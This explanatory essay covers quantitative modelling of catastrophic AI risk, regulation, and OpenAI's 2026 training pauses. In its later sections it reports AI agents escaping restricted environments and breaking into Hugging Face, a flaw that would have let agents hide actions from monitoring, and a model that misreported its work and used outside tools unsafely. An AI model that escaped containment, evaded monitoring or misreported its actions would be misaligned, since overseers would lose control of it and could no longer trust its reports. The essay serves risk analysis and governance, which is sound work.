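A threshold also ignores what people lose while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that very advanced AI might prevent most such deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and AI medicine would give them 1,400. Launching AI with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if:

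(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97 percent

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom counts only people alive today. Someone who also valued future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent them from living.

The simple model also assumes that people must launch now or never. When Bostrom lets them wait for safety research, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He often favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full release, because researchers can then study the actual system.

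A break-even calculation can compare the deaths from delaying AI with the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of humanity. Even if AI would end all death on the day of its release, a one-year delay would save lives in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, the threshold would be 0.4 points.

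A delay reduces the risk that much only if researchers achieve enough in the meantime. Gan models a company that must keep its monthly risk under a ceiling of about 1 percent and reach every milestone no more than 12 months late. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the company has 30 months in total. Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous. At the assumed rate of progress, gaining that knowledge would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both requirements.

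One of Gan's solutions is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development path. The supply of computing power quadruples each year, which reduces the loss from waiting. A company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. At the assumed productivity, the version that loses the least value begins with 7.5 months of safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of the value of five years of customer services. These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The danger of running existing models continues during a pause, and Gan distinguishes it from the danger of building stronger ones.

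### Growth against extinction

Faster growth is another benefit that delay would postpone. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept to get it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. People should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than this many years of consumption:

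growth rate / extinction rate = 10% / 1% = 10

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about 6 years of average consumption. That figure rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should therefore use the AI for a time and then stop. How long they should use it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare can never exceed a fixed limit.

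| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

In his second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk when people adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. In some cases AI also halves the ordinary death rate, and in the most extreme cases it immediately gives people unlimited consumption.

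| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a great deal, because more wealth has diminishing value while a lower death rate directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Giving the future more weight widens this gap. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does.

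Better measurements of AI risk would not settle these disagreements, because γ describes people's preferences and the life-extension figure is a guess about future medicine. Jones admits the models leave out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. The models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would consider extinction worse. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for growth without advanced AI and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

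### How much should a country spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The main case in this March 2025 draft assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over a decade. It also assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent and was zero in a third of the simulations. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right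 number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These recommendations don't fit the value of life they start from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, it lowers the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch is probably because the equations compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Under Jones's test, the best amount to spend is zero when a certain product falls below 1. The draft puts this product at 3 in the main case, but correcting for the ten years would lower it to 0.3, so the best amount would be zero.

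That would not rule out smaller programmes. The main case assumes that safety spending is very inefficient, but the first safeguards might be much better value than the average. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it saves 1,000 expected lives. In a population of 340 million Americans, that means cutting the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million, which a good security programme at the leading AI companies could plausibly do. Justifying spending of 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion, every year for a decade requires the much stronger claim that it would cut the chance by about 0.09 percentage points.

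Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether societies value preventing extinction this highly. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on a programme that halved the risk of a deadly asteroid strike. This implies that the country valued each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones would use over the same period. That spending may have been too low, and Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge small probabilities. But a government that used the lower value would require a safeguard to cut the risk ten times as much to justify the same cost.

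Chevalier also points out that protection from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Competition makes this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because every player suffers it whoever causes it. Showing that restraint is best for humanity may therefore change nothing unless the competitors can agree to it and check that others comply.

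### Buying information and keeping options open

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to find out more. Suppose releasing an AI system would bring $100 billion of benefits if it is safe and $900 billion of losses if it is dangerous. Holding it back brings nothing. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. The table gives the expected results in billions of dollars for three people with different beliefs. (All the figures are invented.)

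| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Expected result without the test | Expected result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 90 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| 5% | Release | 50 | 85.8 | 35.8 |
| 20% | Hold | 0 | 58 | 58 |

All three should support the test if it costs less than $3 billion, including the cost of any delay. The most worried person gains the most, because a good result would make release worthwhile. If the company would release the system even after a bad result, the test is worth nothing to any of them, because its result can't change the decision.

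Tests before release may not reveal every danger. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects by expanding its use, from learning by waiting, where they learn more as time passes. Expansion risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Expanding slowly lets the company stop at a lower level of use if the next period brings bad news.

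This limit provably gives society the best guaranteed result, regardless of how the company learns, how much more it gains from success, or how much it ignores the harm to others. But the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is good, and the guarantee offers no protection if that probability is badly wrong.

The method also requires a regulator to know which steps people can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The regulator therefore has a reason to demand stronger evidence before an open release than before a limited trial. Pauses can also be hard to undo. A company that stops for a year may lose its best researchers to a less careful rival, and starting again would not bring them back.

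## Has this modelling changed how AI is developed?

A risk model changes development only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a developer has drawn a fault tree for an AI agent that escapes from its training environment and attacks other companies. Different findings would support different decisions:

| Finding | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Every route requires the agent to discover unknown software flaws | Test that ability first |
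| Every route passes through one network gateway | Strengthen the gateway |
| The risk is above a limit set in advance | Stop until a safeguard lowers it |
| Most of the damage would fall on other companies | Insure against their claims |
| Nobody knows how often agents try to escape | Pay for research on that |

To price the insurance, an insurer needs numbers. If the model gave a 1 in 500 chance each year of an escape that cost other companies $5 billion, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. The insurer would charge more than that, because it might have to pay the full $5 billion at any time. A gateway that halved the chance should lower the premium, which gives the developer a reason to build it. (These figures are invented.)

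Insurance works only for losses that somebody could pay. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that some expected damage from accidents during training may be acceptable if the developer can pay for it and does, but that unbounded damage is "a very different situation".

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly requires risk modelling. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most advanced models, they agree to gather information, test the model, model the risks (Measure 3.3), estimate how likely and severe those risks are, and keep monitoring the model after release. They also agree to define acceptable risk and to use that definition when deciding whether to continue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,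 explains that companies must complete this process before major decisions, such as releasing a model in the EU or significantly updating one.

The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and specialists have not agreed on what they are. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. One company might submit a flowchart with each step marked low, medium or high, while another might submit a Monte Carlo simulation. Regulators would have trouble rejecting the flowchart as long as specialists doubt that the data justify anything more complicated.

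Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

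California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The MIT expert survey set its thresholds at a million deaths or $100 billion, 20,000 and 100 times higher. A company could therefore assess "catastrophic risk" under California law without considering anything that most people would call a global catastrophe. An advantage of the lower thresholds is that events of that size are common enough for analysts to learn from. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU's rules, largely leaves the method of assessment open.

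New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. There is no equivalent national law, although OpenAI has asked for one. Lehane (2026) promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts.

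### Capability thresholds are not estimates of harm

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Leading policies tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

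Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, OpenAI's reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Touzet and colleagues would count this ability as an input to a risk model, not as an estimate of harm.

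The difference matters when a company decides who may use a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year one user in a million attempts a major attack, that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that a success costs $1 billion. If 100 people have access, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If 10 million have access, it is $100 million, even though the model is no more capable.

Capability thresholds are quicker to apply, though. OpenAI could act on preliminary test results for Astra, whereas SaferAI needed a panel of specialists to estimate the harm from one kind of cyberattack. A threshold is also harder to dispute than a long chain of estimates, if the company sets it before seeing the results.

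Companies still have to choose the thresholds, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticises them for setting numerical ones without rigorous justification. She also calls for a way to hold developers to account when they place a dangerous model in too low a category.

In 2025, Anthropic's policy went a little further towards modelling harm. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Writing such a case requires describing how harm would happen, but not estimating its probability. According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic has also told potential investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Companies include such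 warnings partly to protect themselves from later claims, so this warning is weak evidence that a risk model guides Anthropic's engineering.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making such arguments before training as well. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

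OpenAI's training guidelines include several methods that risk analysts use. According to thezvi's summary, staff would write pre-mortems to record their objections, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a training run. The company would also examine the risks that remain after all the safeguards. But the guidelines do not apply to releasing a model, or even to using it inside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

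A risk model could supply the numbers for such an argument. Suppose an agent tries to escape in 1 training session in 1,000, its sealed environment fails in 1 attempt in 100, and monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. If the failures are independent, 1 session in a million ends in an undetected escape, which means about 10 in 10 million sessions. Now suppose that a flaw in the environment often lets the agent switch off the monitoring as well, so that monitoring misses half of all escapes. The expected number rises to 50. (The figures are invented.)

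Such a shared weakness is realistic. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that only listed the environment and the monitoring as two barriers could miss this flaw. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to use risk models in their safety cases, and warn that a safety case does not aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is.

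thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help analysts, because a company that records only successful escapes cannot estimate how often agents try.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now believes frontier models should be trained without live internet access. This is a firm restriction on one pathway to escape, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely an escape is.

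### Where a scenario became a rule

Extreme scenarios have most clearly influenced rules that companies and governments wrote before they had any experience of the events those rules address. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during the development of a Critical model dates from April 2025, more than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. No unreleased model had caused a catastrophe by then, so the rule must have come from thinking about what such a model could do.

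A second case is the risk that AI systems evade supervision inside the company that built them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California and EU law, applies mainly to models that outsiders can use, but it also covers some internal models because of this risk.

The European Commission hired METR, Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to help its officials watch for loss of control, a scenario that had never happened. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission awarded the contracts in late 2025.

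OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people directing the work, "unless and until it can be done safely". It says this is not happening today. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company is concerned that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, until they lose practical control over its development.

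Developers and officials could have adopted all of these measures without estimating a probability. They are evidence that describing a pathway can influence policy, but not that the quantitative models built since then have done so.

### What drove the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in 2026. The table separates three possible causes of each decision.

| Decision | Actual incident | Test results | Earlier analysis |
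|---|---|---|---|
| July: pause research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Yes | None cited | None cited |
| 7 August: pause internal work on Astra | Recent, but a separate matter | Yes | Yes, the Critical rule |
| August: pause some training for two weeks and keep the largest planned run on hold | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the same rule |
| September: pause training of the most capable models | Yes | None cited | None cited |
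| September: cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited | Yes | Not shown |

The July pause came immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes it to that incident. The pause on 7 August is the best evidence that earlier analysis influenced development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that internal evaluations had suggested Astra might be at the Critical level, and that OpenAI paused work on it until stricter security was in place. The framework already required safeguards at that level.

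OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps separate the rule's effect from the incident's. After the break-in, OpenAI required its new monitoring in training and evaluations that involved tools for all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier system. It extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it decided that Astra might be Critical. The incident alone can't explain why OpenAI monitored Astra more strictly than Sol.

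Even so, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have enforced the rule as firmly without the break-in three weeks earlier. In its statement, OpenAI gives both developments, along with rapid progress in its research, as reasons for slowing down. The statement contains no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe or the damage it would cause, and no explanation of why OpenAI chose two weeks for the training pause.

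OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent might therefore keep running for about an hour after detection. Whether that is short enough depends on how much damage an agent could do in that time. A risk model could estimate this, but OpenAI's statement doesn't include an estimate. The September guidelines propose a system that could pause a run automatically.

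The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause was mainly a response to an incident, and OpenAI used testing to decide when it was safe to start again.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

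OpenAI later described the decision as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations may be true. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work, and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so skipping its successor may have been a relatively small loss for OpenAI.

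Earlier scenarios may have influenced which tests OpenAI ran. Bostrom warned that an AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, which is a good reason to test for deception. But neither Jain's account nor OpenAI's later statement links the tests to such a scenario, and a company might run the same tests just to make a reliable product.

A company could show that modelling had driven such a decision by publishing a dated estimate before testing begins, along with the test result that would make it stop. Outsiders could then check whether the company stopped at that point or only after something had gone wrong.

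### Who should build and check the models?

Developers know most about their systems, but they also have most to gain from a low estimate. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a company $500 million but carry a 1 percent chance of an accident costing other people $100 billion. The expected cost to society is $1 billion. If the company could lose at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $200 million, so an early release looks profitable. (The figures are invented.)

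AiNews quotes a clause in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause might stop a careful company from losing its market to a reckless one, but it also lets the least careful developer affect everyone else's safety standards.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. The events of 2026 support both of them. OpenAI did stop several times, but more than once it did so only after its agents had already got past its controls.

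Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also wanted developers to produce the basic models, with outsiders free to challenge or extend them. The same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it.

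Jackson and colleagues also propose research into assigning auditors at random. In an invented example, ten competent auditors would estimate the same risk at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 percent and so on up to 2 percent, and the legal limit is 1 percent. A company that chose its own auditor could always pass, but with random assignment it would pass half the time. Companies would no longer gain by looking for a lenient auditor, but the result would depend on luck until the auditors' methods improved.

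The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that sign the code must also assign four separate responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

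The code requires independent outside evaluations too, with two exceptions. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, these are for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator and for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The test for similarity includes comparable benchmark performance, which is weak evidence of similar safety. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a new version can be less honest than the model it was meant to replace, and a test of ability wouldn't reveal this.

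### How much should outsiders see?

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether models have tried to, and whether anyone would notice. Each question corresponds to a separate step in a pathway to loss of control, so the answers could improve a risk model.

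*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

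Giving outside organisations access to look for flaws does not guarantee that anyone checks the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but the two organisations said in October that they had not verified this.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their responsibilities. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* ("Researchers dismissed by OpenAI denounce AI risks") reports both accounts, along with an OpenAI executive's statement that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The public can't judge who was right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the procedures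 allowed.

Workshop participants favoured sharing a risk model's main conclusions widely, but sharing the detailed scenarios and exact estimates only with trusted specialists. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have a solution. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise against writing the danger down.

A central body could compare the models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. Participants liked the idea but noted that governments have pushed that panel towards cautious conclusions, and that its reports have understated the pace of warming compared with the upper range of model projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

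### When a risk estimate becomes a permit

A limit on risk is meant to stop dangerous projects, but a company can also use it to defend any project that falls below it. A limit on each new model would also let risks build up, as would the AI Futures Project's monthly cap. In a hypothetical example, if a company released ten models in a year, each with an independent 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, every model would pass a 0.5 percent limit, but their total risk would be about 3.9 percent. A limit on the company's total risk would prevent this, and a limit on the whole industry's would also cover ten companies that released one model each.

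The estimate may also be too low for this use. A regulator needs a reliable upper bound to approve a system, but a model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound.

Another question is who agreed to the limit. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said on a podcast that she would not expect the world to accept even a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. Someone who shares that view could reasonably fear that a published limit of 1 percent would make the risk seem normal.

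A company can release a model without estimating the risk, so refusing to make estimates doesn't solve this problem. One remedy is to block projects whose estimated risk is above a limit, and still require projects below it to pass tests and keep certain protections, such as training without internet access. In October 2026, American agencies published voluntary guidance that combines technical controls and outside auditors with a judgement about risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This leaves the final decision with the people who face the commercial pressure.

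### Using the analysis for defence

Forecasts of danger can also direct work towards protection. In December 2025, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. It was also strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity and setting up an advisory group of experienced defenders, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's research responded to an expected danger before an incident forced it to, although security products can also be profitable.

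The tests during the September pause had a more concrete benefit. While checking its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including some that use popular web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw.

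The discovery shows that examining one pathway, an agent's escape from a training environment, can lead to a fix that protects people who have nothing to do with AI training. It isn't evidence that anyone used a risk model to choose the target, because an incident had prompted those tests.
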